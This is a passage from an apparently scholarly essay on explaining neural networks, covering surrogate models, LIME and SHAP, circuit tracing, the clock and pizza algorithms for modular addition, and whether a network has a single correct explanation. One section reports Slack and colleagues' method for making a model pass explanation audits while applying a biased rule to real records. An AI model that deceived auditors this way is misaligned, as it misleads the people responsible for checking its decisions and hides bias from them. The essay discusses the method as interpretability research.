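Other examples in the same paper fit Rudin's position better. Jung and colleagues used 165,000 court cases to build a checklist that adds up points for a defendant's age and past failures to appear in court. The checklist did as well as random forests that used 64 facts about each defendant. But Jung and colleagues fitted it to the court records rather than to a forest. A court could use the checklist instead of a forest, as Rudin recommends.

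Páez suggests that patients could use the diabetes tree to decide what to change in their lives, since it shows that lower cholesterol and less smoking make a high-risk rating less likely. But a change that lowers the rating may not affect the disease. The tree imitates the forest, which imitates the statistics of diabetes, and either step could introduce an error. Páez accepts that surrogates do not supply the missing causal knowledge and treats them as a first step towards it.

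Oh's *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) argues that the gap between the explanation and the world matters more to scientists than the gap between the explanation and the network. Critics such as Rudin ask how well a simple model matches the network it approximates. Scientists want to know about the natural phenomenon that the network itself approximates, and they can often directly test what the simple model suggests about that phenomenon.

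Oh's example is a study in which Klein and colleagues trained networks to recognise type 2 diabetes in images of the human pancreas, then used several methods to see what the networks relied on. The best network relied mainly on nerve structures and on cells other than the insulin-making beta cells that research on the disease usually focuses on. The explanations also highlighted fat cells. The researchers then measured the distance from fat cells to the clusters of hormone-producing cells and found that it was significantly shorter in people with diabetes, after adjusting for age, sex and body mass index.

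This is a good use for an explanation, but it doesn't show that the explanation was faithful. The measurement would still be valid even if the methods had misdescribed what the network was doing. It also doesn't help the loan applicant, who wants to know about the bank's network, not the nature of debt. Oh also argues that accepting a readable model of a network is in principle the same as accepting a readable model of the world. But using p to learn about f depends on two approximations, while fitting a readable model directly to the data depends on one. Oh acknowledges relying on a single case study and not specifying how much falsehood is acceptable or how to measure it.

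### Right answers from the wrong inputs

A surrogate can agree with a model in most cases and still rely on inputs the model doesn't use. Suppose a network predicts rearrest for anyone with more than three prior offences and uses no other information. In a town with two ethnic groups of 500 people each, 450 people in group A and 50 in group B have more than three. A surrogate that predicts rearrest for everyone in group A and no one in group B would agree with the network about 900 of the 1,000 people. But a defendant who was given this surrogate as an explanation would wrongly conclude that the network's prediction was based on their ethnicity.

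Rudin thinks ProPublica mistook a feature of a stand-in model for a feature of COMPAS, a commercial risk score. Its reporters fitted a linear model to the scores COMPAS had given real defendants. Their model used race, and they concluded that COMPAS did too, even after allowing for age and criminal history. But COMPAS does not seem to be linear, so the linear model could have used race to make up for a curve it had no other way to fit. Rudin proposes calling such models "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

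Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, draw on this argument to classify surrogates as how-possibly explanations. A surrogate shows one way the network might reach its outputs, not how it does. Philosophers use the same term for the kind of explanation Schelling's model offered before sociologists had evidence from real cities.

Doboszewski and Elder do not think astronomers need anything better. The team that produced the first images of black holes ran several algorithms on the same telescope data. They trusted the bright ring because it appeared with every algorithm, and distrusted the bright spots on the ring because their positions changed from one algorithm to another. Astronomers could check a neural network against the other algorithms in the same way, without examining its internal workings. This shows whether a method is reliable, but it doesn't explain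 why the method gave a particular answer. Doboszewski and Elder accept that defendants may be entitled to know why, while a mistake about a black hole is unlikely to do anyone serious harm.

The surrogate in the invented town fails a simple test. If someone changes the group on a person's record and leaves the offences alone, the surrogate's prediction changes but the network's does not. ProPublica could not run this test because it had only the scores of real people, whose race and record are correlated. LIME and SHAP do better because they run the model on altered records. In the invented town, LIME would give the group a weight of about zero, because changing it does not affect the network's prediction.

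LIME and SHAP rely mostly on altered records, which often look odd. Changing only a person's age, for example, may produce a 19-year-old with thirty years of convictions. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues used this to make both methods give misleading explanations. They built a program that first checked whether a record looked real or altered. It applied a biased rule, such as one based on race, to records that looked real, and a harmless rule to those that looked altered. LIME and SHAP could therefore report that a harmless input drove the predictions, although the program applied the biased rule to nearly all real people. According to Páez, a 2021 paper by Slack and others showed that people can also manipulate explanations that describe the closest alternative case.

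The trick requires someone who wants to deceive, and most companies probably don't. But it shows that matching a model under intervention is good evidence only if the interventions resemble the changes people want to know about. Even a network built without any intent to deceive may behave strangely on records unlike any in its training data, and its responses to those records are then poor evidence of how it treats real applicants.

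### Rebuilding a model from its explanations

If an explanation correctly describes how each input affects a model's output, people should be able to use it to predict the output. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, turned this idea into a test. They converted each explanation into one curve for each input, then predicted the model's output for a new case by reading a value off each curve and adding the values up. They fitted only the overall level, so that clever fitting could not give a bad explanation a good score.

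Selbæk and Hammer compared SHAP and LIME with two methods that produce curves directly. A partial dependence plot (PDP) sets one input to the same value in every record, averages the model's outputs, and repeats this for other values. Accumulated local effects (ALE) change an input slightly, only in records that already have a similar value, and add up the resulting changes in output. To get curves from SHAP and LIME, Selbæk and Hammer averaged the contributions each method assigned to an input across cases with similar values of that input.

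They used 13 real datasets, on subjects from wine quality to heart disease, and trained four kinds of model on each, including a neural network. They repeated everything on 20 random divisions of the data. The table gives the R² between the rebuilt predictions and the model's own, on cases not used to fit either. A score of 0 is no better than always giving the average output, and a negative score is worse.

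| Method | Curves as they are | Curves with their values shuffled | Curves rescaled to fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.798 | −0.416 | 0.823 |
| ALE | 0.713 | −0.741 | 0.806 |
| PDP | 0.702 | −0.654 | 0.805 |
| LIME | 0.540 | −0.218 | 0.762 |

Shuffling keeps the heights of a curve but attaches them to the wrong input values. This makes the scores collapse, so the test is sensitive to what the explanations contain. In the last column, Selbæk and Hammer stretch or shrink each curve to fit the model. LIME improves most, which suggests that its curves have roughly the right shapes but are too flat.

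SHAP's lead depends on the data. Selbæk and Hammer prove that if the inputs are statistically independent, adding up PDP curves imitates a model as closely as any sum of separate curves can. On five artificial datasets with independent inputs, SHAP did slightly worse than PDP, as the proof implies. In real data, inputs such as age and blood pressure tend to rise together. A PDP then runs the model on combinations that rarely occur, the weakness that Slack and colleagues exploited.

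Correlated inputs seem to make partial dependence plots (PDPs) less accurate for neural networks than for some other models. On artificial data with very strongly correlated inputs, PDP curves reproduced a random forest's outputs with an R² of 0.905, but a neural network's with only 0.541. Selbæk and Hammer suggest, but have not tested, that this is because the trees in a forest keep their outputs within the range they learned, while a network's outputs can be extremely high or low.

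They also tested several scores that researchers use to compare explanations, by adding noise to explanations and comparing the scores before and after. Two of the scores are better when an explanation concentrates on a few inputs, and on each of these the noisy version got the better score about two-thirds of the time. Noise tends to exaggerate one input at the expense of the others, which makes the explanation look simpler. This is evidence that researchers who select explanations for convenience may get less faithful ones.

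Selbæk and Hammer think their results count somewhat against Rudin. On the two-class datasets, they measured accuracy on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The black boxes averaged 0.917. A readable model that adds up one smooth curve per input, fitted directly to the data, scored 0.900. The predictions they rebuilt from SHAP scored 0.895. They argue that people could therefore keep the more accurate black box and learn almost as much from its explanation as from the readable model.

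However, the readable model's curves show exactly what it computes, while SHAP's curves omit part of what the black box computes. Selbæk and Hammer attribute the remaining gap between the explanations and the black box to interactions between inputs, which no sum of separate curves can represent. Capturing these interactions is also the black box's main advantage over the readable model. If the bank refuses someone because its network responds to a particular combination of income and debts, the explanation leaves out that interaction, even though the bank kept the network to capture such interactions. Selbæk and Hammer say their scores do not settle the debate, since people also need to be able to audit and contest decisions.

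Their test also compares only outputs, so an explanation would score the same for two models that compute the same outputs in different ways. Such a test is enough for an applicant who wants to know which facts counted, but not for an engineer who wants to know how the network combined them.

### Replacing part of the network

Researchers at the AI company Anthropic have tried to build a stand-in that copies more than a model's outputs. *Circuit Tracing* (2025), by Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues, describes a "replacement model" for an 18-layer language model. A transformer like this one alternates attention layers with blocks of units that process the information at each word separately. These units are hard to interpret because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things.

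The researchers trained a substitute for the blocks, which they call a cross-layer transcoder. It has far more units than the blocks it replaces, and they trained it to reproduce the blocks' output while keeping nearly all of its own units at zero on any given text. Researchers call the transcoder's units features, and can often name one, such as "Texas", by looking at the texts that activate it. Each feature can contribute to the output of several later blocks, which shortens the chain of steps that people have to follow.

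When the researchers replaced all the blocks, the new network chose the same next word as the original only about half the time. To explain how the original handles a particular text, they therefore corrected the replacement by copying the original's attention patterns, which record how much each word draws on each of the others, and adding back whatever the transcoder got wrong. The corrected version then matched the original exactly on that text. As with SHAP's shares, the method guarantees the match, so the match is not evidence that the explanation is right.

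The researchers then draw an attribution graph, a diagram that shows how strongly each word and each active feature affects other features and the final output. The corrections appear in it as "error nodes", which have an effect but no interpretation. If much of the output depends on error nodes, much of the explanation is missing. The graph also doesn't explain why the network attended to one word and not another, because the researchers copy the attention patterns. *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), Anthropic's announcement of tools for making such graphs, describes the graphs as "(partially)" revealing the steps a model takes.

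Better evidence comes from interventions on the original network. In a companion paper, Jack Lindsey and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The graph suggested that the network first activates features for Texas and then uses them to reach "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original network and put in features for California, the network answered "Sacramento". With the free Python package *circuit-tracer*, anyone can do similar experiments on models whose weights are public, by setting features to chosen values and watching the output.

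If the Texas features had merely accompanied the answer without contributing to it, replacing them would not have changed it. The successful swap is therefore evidence for the graph of a kind that LIME never provides for its weights, because LIME changes only a network's input, not what happens inside it.

Without such experiments, researchers could miss that a replacement computes the same outputs as the original in a different way. Suppose that part of a network receives two numbers, a and b, each either 0 or 1, and has to return 1 if they differ and 0 otherwise. It might compute a + b − 2ab, while its replacement computes (a − b)². These give the same result in all four cases, so the error node is always zero and the graph looks complete. But only the original multiplies a by b. If someone forces that product to zero when both numbers are 1, the original returns 2 instead of 0. This can't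 be predicted from the graph, which has no node for the product.

Researchers can look for such differences by intervening at many points, but each experiment tests only the step it changes. The California swap confirms that the Texas features help produce "Austin". It doesn't rule out other routes from "Dallas" to the answer, and Lindsey and colleagues' graph includes a more direct one.

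## Whether a neural network has one correct explanation

Swapping Texas for California confirmed one route by which Claude 3.5 Haiku gets from "Dallas" to "Austin", but there may be others. Suppose two teams study the same network and publish different accounts of how it works. If explanations are there to be found, further work should lead the teams to agree, or show that they were describing different parts of the network. If an explanation is only a convenient imitation, there is no reason to expect agreement, because many imitations can fit the same network.

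### The case for a single explanation

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) argues that neural networks contain explanations that researchers can extract. Data that follow a rule can be compressed, as when thousands of measurements of a pendulum's position are reduced to one equation and a starting point. Training data follow rules too, the paper argues, and a network that does well on new data must have captured some of them in its internal structure. The paper calls the network's own steps, described in terms of what the network has learned to represent, an "ur-explanation".

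This lets them separate two meanings of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful if it also matches what happens inside the network, stage by stage. They then define mechanistic interpretability by four requirements on its explanations:

- *Model-level*: they are about the trained network, not about the wider system that uses it.
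- *Ontic*: they refer to things that really exist inside the network.
- *Causal-mechanistic*: they trace a continuous chain of causes, step by step.
- *Falsifiable*: they make predictions that could turn out wrong.

LIME's straight line fails the ontic requirement, because nothing inside the network corresponds to it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that mechanistic interpretability depends on what they call explanatory optimism, the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms of networks that generalise.

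They also argue that a network has only one ur-explanation. This is true at the lowest level, since the network performs one definite series of multiplications and additions for each input. But nobody can follow that series, and there may be several good ways to summarize it, so the claim matters only if those summaries also converge.

In one well-known case, researchers trained small networks to combine two reorderings of a list into the single reordering that has the same effect. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) concluded that the networks represent each reordering as a matrix (a table of numbers) and multiply the matrices. Dashiell Stander and colleagues studied networks trained in the same way and concluded that they sort reorderings into families, such as all those that move the first item to third place. Both accounts looked valid by the usual tests,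 but they describe different steps.

To help with such cases, Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), collect criteria from the philosophy of science for ranking explanations. An explanation should fit the data that researchers already had (accuracy) and data they collect later (fruitfulness). It should be simple, connect observations that otherwise look unrelated, and appeal to general laws where it can. It should also be hard to vary, which they define with the quantity

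log P(data | E) − k(E),

where E is the explanation and k(E) measures its complexity. E is hard to vary if no small edit increases this quantity. If both terms are in bits, a patch that takes 10 bits to state is worth adding only if it makes the data more than 1,024 times as probable. Someone who keeps adding epicycles to fit a new orbit has to pay for every circle.

These criteria can conflict. Ayonrinde and Jaburi list three measures of simplicity (the number of things an explanation assumes, its length, and the length of the shortest program that generates it) and acknowledge that these measures may rank the same explanations differently. A defender of the mimicry thesis could also object that simplicity is just convenience, but that objection doesn't work against fruitfulness, because what a network does with new inputs doesn't depend on what people find easy to understand.

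### Adding numbers on a circle

Researchers have tried hardest to agree on one explanation for networks that do modular addition, the arithmetic of clocks, in which three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock. The task is to add two numbers, a and b, and give the remainder after dividing by a fixed number p, which is 12 for a clock. Given a and b, a network scores every possible answer c and chooses the one with the highest score.

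Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer on this task with p = 113. They found that its scores closely followed a weighted sum of terms of the form

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p),

with one term for each of a few whole numbers k, called frequencies. The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when a + b − c is a multiple of p, which happens only at the right answer. The table shows the scores for p = 7, a = 3 and b = 5, with equal weights. The sum is 8, which leaves a remainder of 1.

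| Answer c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |

A single frequency would be enough to rank the right answer first, but only by a small margin. With k = 1, the answer 1 scores 0.38 higher than its neighbours, and with p = 113 the gap would be less than 0.002. Adding frequencies widens the gap because wrong answers that score well on one frequency score badly on another.

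To calculate these scores, the network first places each number on a circle for each frequency, so that a has the coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/p. It then finds the point for the sum by multiplying coordinates:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb),

with a similar formula for the sine. In the example with k = 1, the cosines of 3 and 5 are −0.90 and −0.22 and their sines are 0.43 and −0.97. The formula gives 0.20 + 0.42 = 0.62, which is the cosine for the number 1.

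Nanda and colleagues' network used five frequencies. A sum of five cosine terms accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's more than 1.4 million scores. Replacing those scores with the ones the sum produced lowered the error on unseen pairs of numbers. Removing the five frequencies from the network reduced its performance to chance, and removing the rest slightly improved it.

The explanation also helped with a puzzle about training. The network saw only 30% of the possible pairs. It soon got all of those right but failed on the rest until, after about 10,000 passes through the data, it quite suddenly learned to add them too. Nanda and colleagues tracked the five frequencies through training and found that they grew steadily before the jump. The jump itself came as training removed the memorised answers. Knowing the algorithm let them measure progress that the network's accuracy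 did not show. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition (2026)* has since traced the frequencies to the network's random starting weights, which favour some frequencies over others.

### Clocks and pizzas

Nanda and colleagues' explanation described their network well but was not true of every network that can add. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks with p = 59. A standard transformer used the method above, which they call the clock. When they fixed the transformer's attention so that it could not use attention to multiply, it still got the right answers, but by a different method, which they call the pizza.

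A pizza network also places the numbers on circles. But instead of adding the angles, it takes the point halfway between a and b, which usually lies inside the circle. All pairs with the same answer have their midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network can find the answer by working out which line it is on. This requires absolute values, which simple units can easily compute, and no multiplication of one input by the other. The score for each answer becomes

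|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).

The extra factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre. Here is what each method gives the right answer for four pairs that add up to 1 when p = 7 and k = 1:

| Pair | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0 and 1 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 3 and 5 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| 2 and 6 | 1.00 | 0.22 |

Both methods always choose the right answer, so the answers alone can't distinguish them. But 2 and 6 are almost opposite each other on the circle, so their midpoint is close to the centre, where all the lines meet. A little noise would be enough to make a pizza network get this pair wrong.

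Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell the methods apart. In the network with fixed attention, they isolated the circles and compared the network's scores with both formulas. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores, and the clock formula about 75%. With only one circle, the network was right about 33% of the time and always failed at certain differences between a and b, as the pizza formula implies. With three circles it was right 91% of the time, because pairs that are opposite each other on one circle are closer together on another.

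They also turned up a network's attention gradually and found a sharp switch from pizza to clock. Some networks near the switch may use the clock on some circles and the pizza on others. Many networks used neither in a clean form. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers, and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers, arranged the numbers in clear circles. The others placed them along lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study.

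These results show that different networks can need different explanations, as do the results from transformers that learned to sort. This is compatible with each network having one correct explanation. For the network with fixed attention, the evidence clearly favoured the pizza algorithm.

### One algorithm or two

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that clocks and pizzas are two versions of the same algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, a result about finding a number from its remainders. If a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, it must be 3, 10, 17 and so on. If it also leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10, 23, 36 and so on, which means it is 10, the only number on both lists.

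A prime such as 7 has no factors to divide by, but a network can do something similar with looser groups, each made up of numbers that are close together on one frequency's circle. In the table of scores for 3 + 5, the answers with a positive score are 0, 1 and 2 for the first frequency, 1, 4 and 5 for the second, and 1, 3 and 6 for the third. Only 1 belongs to all three groups. McCracken and colleagues prove that units which respond to a single frequency pick out groups of this kind, and they found such units in clock networks, pizza networks and networks without attention.

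McCracken and colleagues' theory also predicts that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of p. For p = 113, their formula implies that four randomly chosen frequencies have at least a 50% chance of scoring the right answer above every other by a tenth of its own score. Nanda and colleagues' network had five frequencies. In McCracken and colleagues' own networks, the number of frequencies grew roughly logarithmically for both prime and non-prime p.

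Only some of these accounts are rivals. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use a scheme from the neuroscientist David Marr, who distinguished three levels of description: what a system computes and why, the algorithm and representations it uses, and its physical implementation. All the accounts give the same description of what the networks compute. The clock and the pizza are rival explanations of one circle in one network, because they predict different scores for 2 and 6. The account with overlapping groups is compatible with either, because it describes the algorithm more abstractly and leaves open how the network produces the groups. Similarly, one can describe a search through a maze without saying how the program stores the list of places still to visit.

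The abstract account covers more networks but predicts less about each one. For example, it does not imply that a pizza network will be least confident about numbers on opposite sides of the circle. As with the nerve, people choose the level of description that suits their interests, but whether a description at that level is right depends on the networks.

McCracken and colleagues think their account also fits the networks that combine reorderings, because the families that Stander and colleagues found are a strict version of the same groups. Researchers in this area have therefore moved closer to agreement, though it took several years of work on a simple task.

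### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Agreement among researchers on an explanation is weak evidence that it is the only correct one if nobody has looked for alternatives. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, searched exhaustively for alternatives in a network small enough to allow it. The network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed exclusive or (XOR), which gives 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise.

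They started with a common strategy in mechanistic interpretability: find a circuit, then interpret it. They deleted parts of the network in every possible combination and found 85 remaining circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. Then they looked for ways to read the units in each circuit as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that were consistent with the units' activity. They found an average of 536 per circuit, or more than 45,000 altogether.

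The opposite strategy is to write down an algorithm and look for it in the network. Méloux and colleagues tested two algorithms for XOR with paired interventions, each of which gave part of the network the value it would have had for another input. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and between them they fitted the network in 159 ways.

One piece of a network can support several readings. Suppose a unit adds its two inputs, each 0 or 1, so that its value is 0, 1, 1 or 2 in the four possible cases. Someone who counts every value above 0.5 as "on" will say that the unit computes OR, while someone who draws the line at 1.5 will say that it computes AND. They don't really disagree about the unit, and "it adds the inputs" is a better description than either.

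Some of the 45,000 readings may be no more opposed than these two, but others describe different ways of computing the answer. For example, one can compute XOR by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or by checking separately whether only the left input is 1 and whether only the right input is 1. If a network uses only one of these methods, an explanation should identify which one.

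The number of circuits is less troubling than it looks, because deletion is a weak test. A circuit that computes XOR on its own may contribute little when the rest of the network is present. Similarly, an office with two printers can manage with either, but that doesn't show which one printed a particular letter. The results for whole algorithms are harder to dismiss, because both algorithms passed a test that involved changing the network from inside.

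As Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match between an algorithm and their units. Training a network on several logic tasks at once reduced these counts, perhaps because it had less spare capacity, but they stopped falling after four tasks. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

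Choosing the simplest explanation does not solve the problem. Méloux and colleagues question whether one extra unit is enough reason to reject a completely different explanation. They think a stricter standard might help, one that requires an explanation to account for all of the network's states and justify whatever it leaves out. They also consider accepting several explanations, as long as each helps people predict and control the network. Physicists already work with two formulations of classical mechanics, Lagrange's and Hamilton's, which seem to describe different things but make the same predictions.

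### Mappings that do the work themselves

Paired interventions depend on a mapping between the algorithm's variables and the network's activity. A variable may be spread over many units, so the mapping can usually recombine the units' values before picking out the variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the mapping can recombine these values in any reversible way, it can match almost any network to any algorithm for the same task.

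The proof depends on a network's activity usually identifying its input. A powerful enough mapping can identify the input, compute the value the algorithm's variable should have, and store that value in a slot. If researchers change the value in the slot, the mapping runs in reverse and produces activity that makes the rest of the network give the answer the algorithm requires. The network and the algorithm match perfectly, but the mapping has done the algorithm's computation.

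Sutter and colleagues list five assumptions. The possible inputs must be countable, as sentences are. No layer may lose information about the input, and every layer must be able to lead to every output. The network must have room for the algorithm's steps in the right order, and it must solve the task. They consider these assumptions reasonable in most cases but acknowledge that some networks violate them.

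In their experiments, even networks that could not do the task matched an algorithm for it. The task was to complete sentences such as "Anna and Ben found a coin, and Ben gave it to", where the correct answer is "Anna". The algorithm works out the order of the names and uses it to choose the answer. With a complex mapping between network and algorithm, language models of every size they tried matched this algorithm perfectly, even when the models were untrained, with random weights, and could not complete the sentences.

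The obvious fix is to allow only simple mappings. Most researchers already use linear ones, which can rotate the space of possible activity but cannot bend it. With a linear mapping, the largest model's match improved roughly as the model learned the task, and came close to perfect only at the end of training. In another network, the linear match was much worse in the third layer than in earlier ones, which seemed to show where the network stored its variables. This difference disappeared with a complex mapping.

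But requiring a linear mapping assumes that networks store information linearly, and researchers have found cases where they apparently don't. The requirement may therefore cause researchers to miss what is there, but if any mapping is allowed, they will find whatever they look for. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much to restrict the mapping between these extremes, and they recommend deciding case by case.

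Testing the mapping on new material is a more promising check. When Sutter and colleagues tested a complex mapping on sentences with names absent from its training data, the match was poor. Their proof shows that a perfect mapping exists, but not that anyone could learn it from examples and apply it to new cases. A mapping that works only for the names in its training data has probably memorised them, much as Nanda and colleagues' network at first memorised its sums.

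### Explanations of untrained networks

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain whose activity predicted what the photographs showed, because it tested a great many places without correcting for the number of tests. If 10,000 places contain only noise and each has a 5% chance of passing a test, about 500 will pass.

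In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) collect similar findings about neural networks. They gave 300 texts from film reviews to a copy of the language model BERT with random weights. A simple classifier could still use the model's internal activity to tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones better than chance. Other researchers had shown that saliency maps can look just as plausible after someone randomises a network's weights. Sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activity into features that people can often name, also find seemingly meaningful features in untrained networks.

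Some of these findings are true but misleading. Random weights scramble a sentence without destroying the information in it, so a classifier may be able to tell the scrambled form of "wonderful" from the scrambled form of "dreadful". That information is in the network, but it came from the sentence, so it would be wrong to conclude that the network had learned to judge reviews.

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues propose repeating every analysis on randomised copies of the network and counting only what it finds in the trained network beyond what it finds in the copies. When they did this for classifiers like the one above, some findings disappeared and others became much weaker. They call this test a very low bar. It rules out explanations that would fit any network, but it can't help researchers choose between two explanations that fit the trained network but not the randomised ones.

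Interventions are a stronger control, though they can mislead too. When researchers remove a part of a network that seems responsible for some behaviour, other parts sometimes compensate and the behaviour stays the same, which is called the hydra effect. An intervention can also send activity down a path the network doesn't normally use. The output then changes as the explanation predicts, even though the explanation misdescribes what the network usually does.

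Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues see the underlying problem as that a network's activity often fits more than one explanation. They want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, stating its uncertainty and testing it against specific rivals. They describe explanations as surrogate models that help people predict and manipulate a system, and cite van Fraassen and Cartwright in support. This view is close to the mimicry thesis, but it also requires an imitation to keep working when someone interferes with the network.

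### Replacing a network's representations with an equation

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, combined a restricted mapping with interventions and a test on new material to study how networks represent order. If a network represented "cats chase dogs" by adding together a list of numbers for each word, "dogs chase cats" would have the same representation. They hypothesize that networks multiply each word's numbers by numbers for its role, such as subject or object, before adding.

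In a toy version, the letters A, B and C are 1, 2 and 3, and the roles "first" and "second" are (1, 0) and (0, 1). CA is then 3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) = (3, 1), and AC is (1, 3). Subtracting (3, 0) from the code for CA and adding (2, 0) changes the first letter from C to B, giving (2, 1), the code for BA. Real networks use hundreds or thousands of numbers, stretched and rotated so that nobody could see the pattern by looking.

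McCoy and colleagues first studied small networks that reverse lists of letters. The first half of each network turns the list into numbers, and the second half turns those numbers into the reversed list. The researchers fitted an equation of this form to the first half's output, then gave the second half the equation's numbers instead. All ten copies of the network still reversed at least 99.98% of the lists correctly when each letter's role was its position counted from both ends. The copies did badly when the role was the position counted only from the left, or when all letters had the same role.

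Another version of the equation based each letter's role on its neighbours, which gave it 729 possible roles instead of 21, but it fitted less well. So the equation did not succeed just because it had many numbers to adjust. Sutter and colleagues' unrestricted mapping, by contrast, would have fitted anything.

They then tested GPT-OSS-20b, a language model from OpenAI, on arithmetic, logic puzzles, short computer programs and three kinds of grammatical change. In every layer, they replaced its representations of the varying part of each question with the output of an equation. When the roles suited the task, the model's accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of normal. They also tried 31 kinds of intervention. In one, they changed the role of "polite" in "The economists stopped the polite tourists", and the model then usually answered as if the economists had been polite. On average,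 the interventions had the intended effect 90% of the time.

They fitted the equation to lists that left out certain combinations, such as C in third place, and then tested it on lists that contained them. If a network stored "C in third place" as an item unrelated to C in other places, the equation would have had no basis for a prediction. It did much better than guessing for nearly all the networks, although GPT-OSS's arithmetic was an exception.

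The equation is still an idealisation. McCoy and colleagues trained a separate program to reconstruct complicated sentences from the numbers that GPT-OSS attached to the final full stop. Although the program was trained only on the model's own numbers, it got 71% of the sentences exactly right from those and 96% from the equation's version of them. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the model has this structure imperfectly and that the equation describes a cleaner version of it, as a physicist might say of a pendulum and its formula.

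Their test does not show that the equation is the only correct one. Roles that count from both ends can also describe a network that counts only from the left, because the extra distinctions can go unused. Many other proposals about how networks combine words and roles are special cases of the same equation, and the test can't distinguish between them. McCoy and colleagues wanted to know whether networks have structure of this general kind, and did not try to identify the exact version. To identify it, someone could start from an equation that works and keep removing distinctions until the network's answers got worse.

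## Whether large neural networks can be explained at all

Researchers needed several years to come close to agreeing on how small networks add two numbers. The language models people use every day are vastly larger and do far more. Some writers hold that there is nothing left to explain about these models because their makers already know how they work. Others hold that no account of something so large could be both correct and short enough to follow. Many researchers expect to explain such models in part, though they disagree about how much.

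### What the makers of a network already know

Mysterianism is the idea that people can never understand the human mind. Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026), in *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, argue that this attitude makes no sense for machines. People designed and built neural networks, so they know their structure, what each one is for, and which function it is meant to approximate. Nobody can predict everything a pendulum or a database will do, but experts still understand them. Guest and colleagues think talk of mystery mainly helps to sell artificial intelligence.

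These points are all correct, but together they leave a gap. The gap is easy to see using David Marr's three levels of description, which helped sort out the rival accounts of modular addition. The table applies these levels to the small transformers that learned to sort lists.

| Level | Question | What the makers knew after training |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | What does the system do, and why? | It puts whole numbers in order |
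| Algorithm | By what steps, and on what representation of the numbers? | Very little |
| Implementation | What carries out the steps? | Multiplications and additions, with every weight on file |

All the copies had the same task and design, so no one could have told from the top or bottom row that some of them failed on lists of consecutive numbers.

A programmer who writes a database chooses its algorithm, whereas the makers of a neural network choose its layers and training data, and the training procedure determines the rest. Understanding a single unit isn't enough to explain the network. One unit of the usual kind can't compute exclusive or, whatever its weights, but a handful of units can, in several ways. So Guest and colleagues are right that there is nothing mystical about neural networks. People lack ordinary knowledge of the middle level, which experiments can supply.

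### Whether a list of weights is an explanation

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, also think networks are already explainable, but their reasons come from the philosophy of science. They argue that four established accounts of explanation apply to networks as they would to anything else: Hempel and Oppenheim's derivation from laws, Hempel's later version for statistical laws, Wesley Salmon's account in terms of interacting causal processes, and the mechanist account in terms of parts and activities.

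Suppose someone asks why a network classified a photograph in a certain way. On the first account, the answer lists the brightness of every pixel, every weight and connection, and the rule that the network gives the most probable label. The label then follows by deduction. A bigger network makes the list longer, but the label still follows in the same way. Erasmus and colleagues use the name "indefeasibility thesis" for the claim that adding complexity to an explanation doesn't make the thing being explained any less explainable, although it may make the explanation much harder to understand.

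In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez replies that the thesis is either trivial or false. It is trivial if "explanation" means whatever caused the output, known or unknown, but Páez thinks it is false if an explanation has to be a true description that somebody can give.

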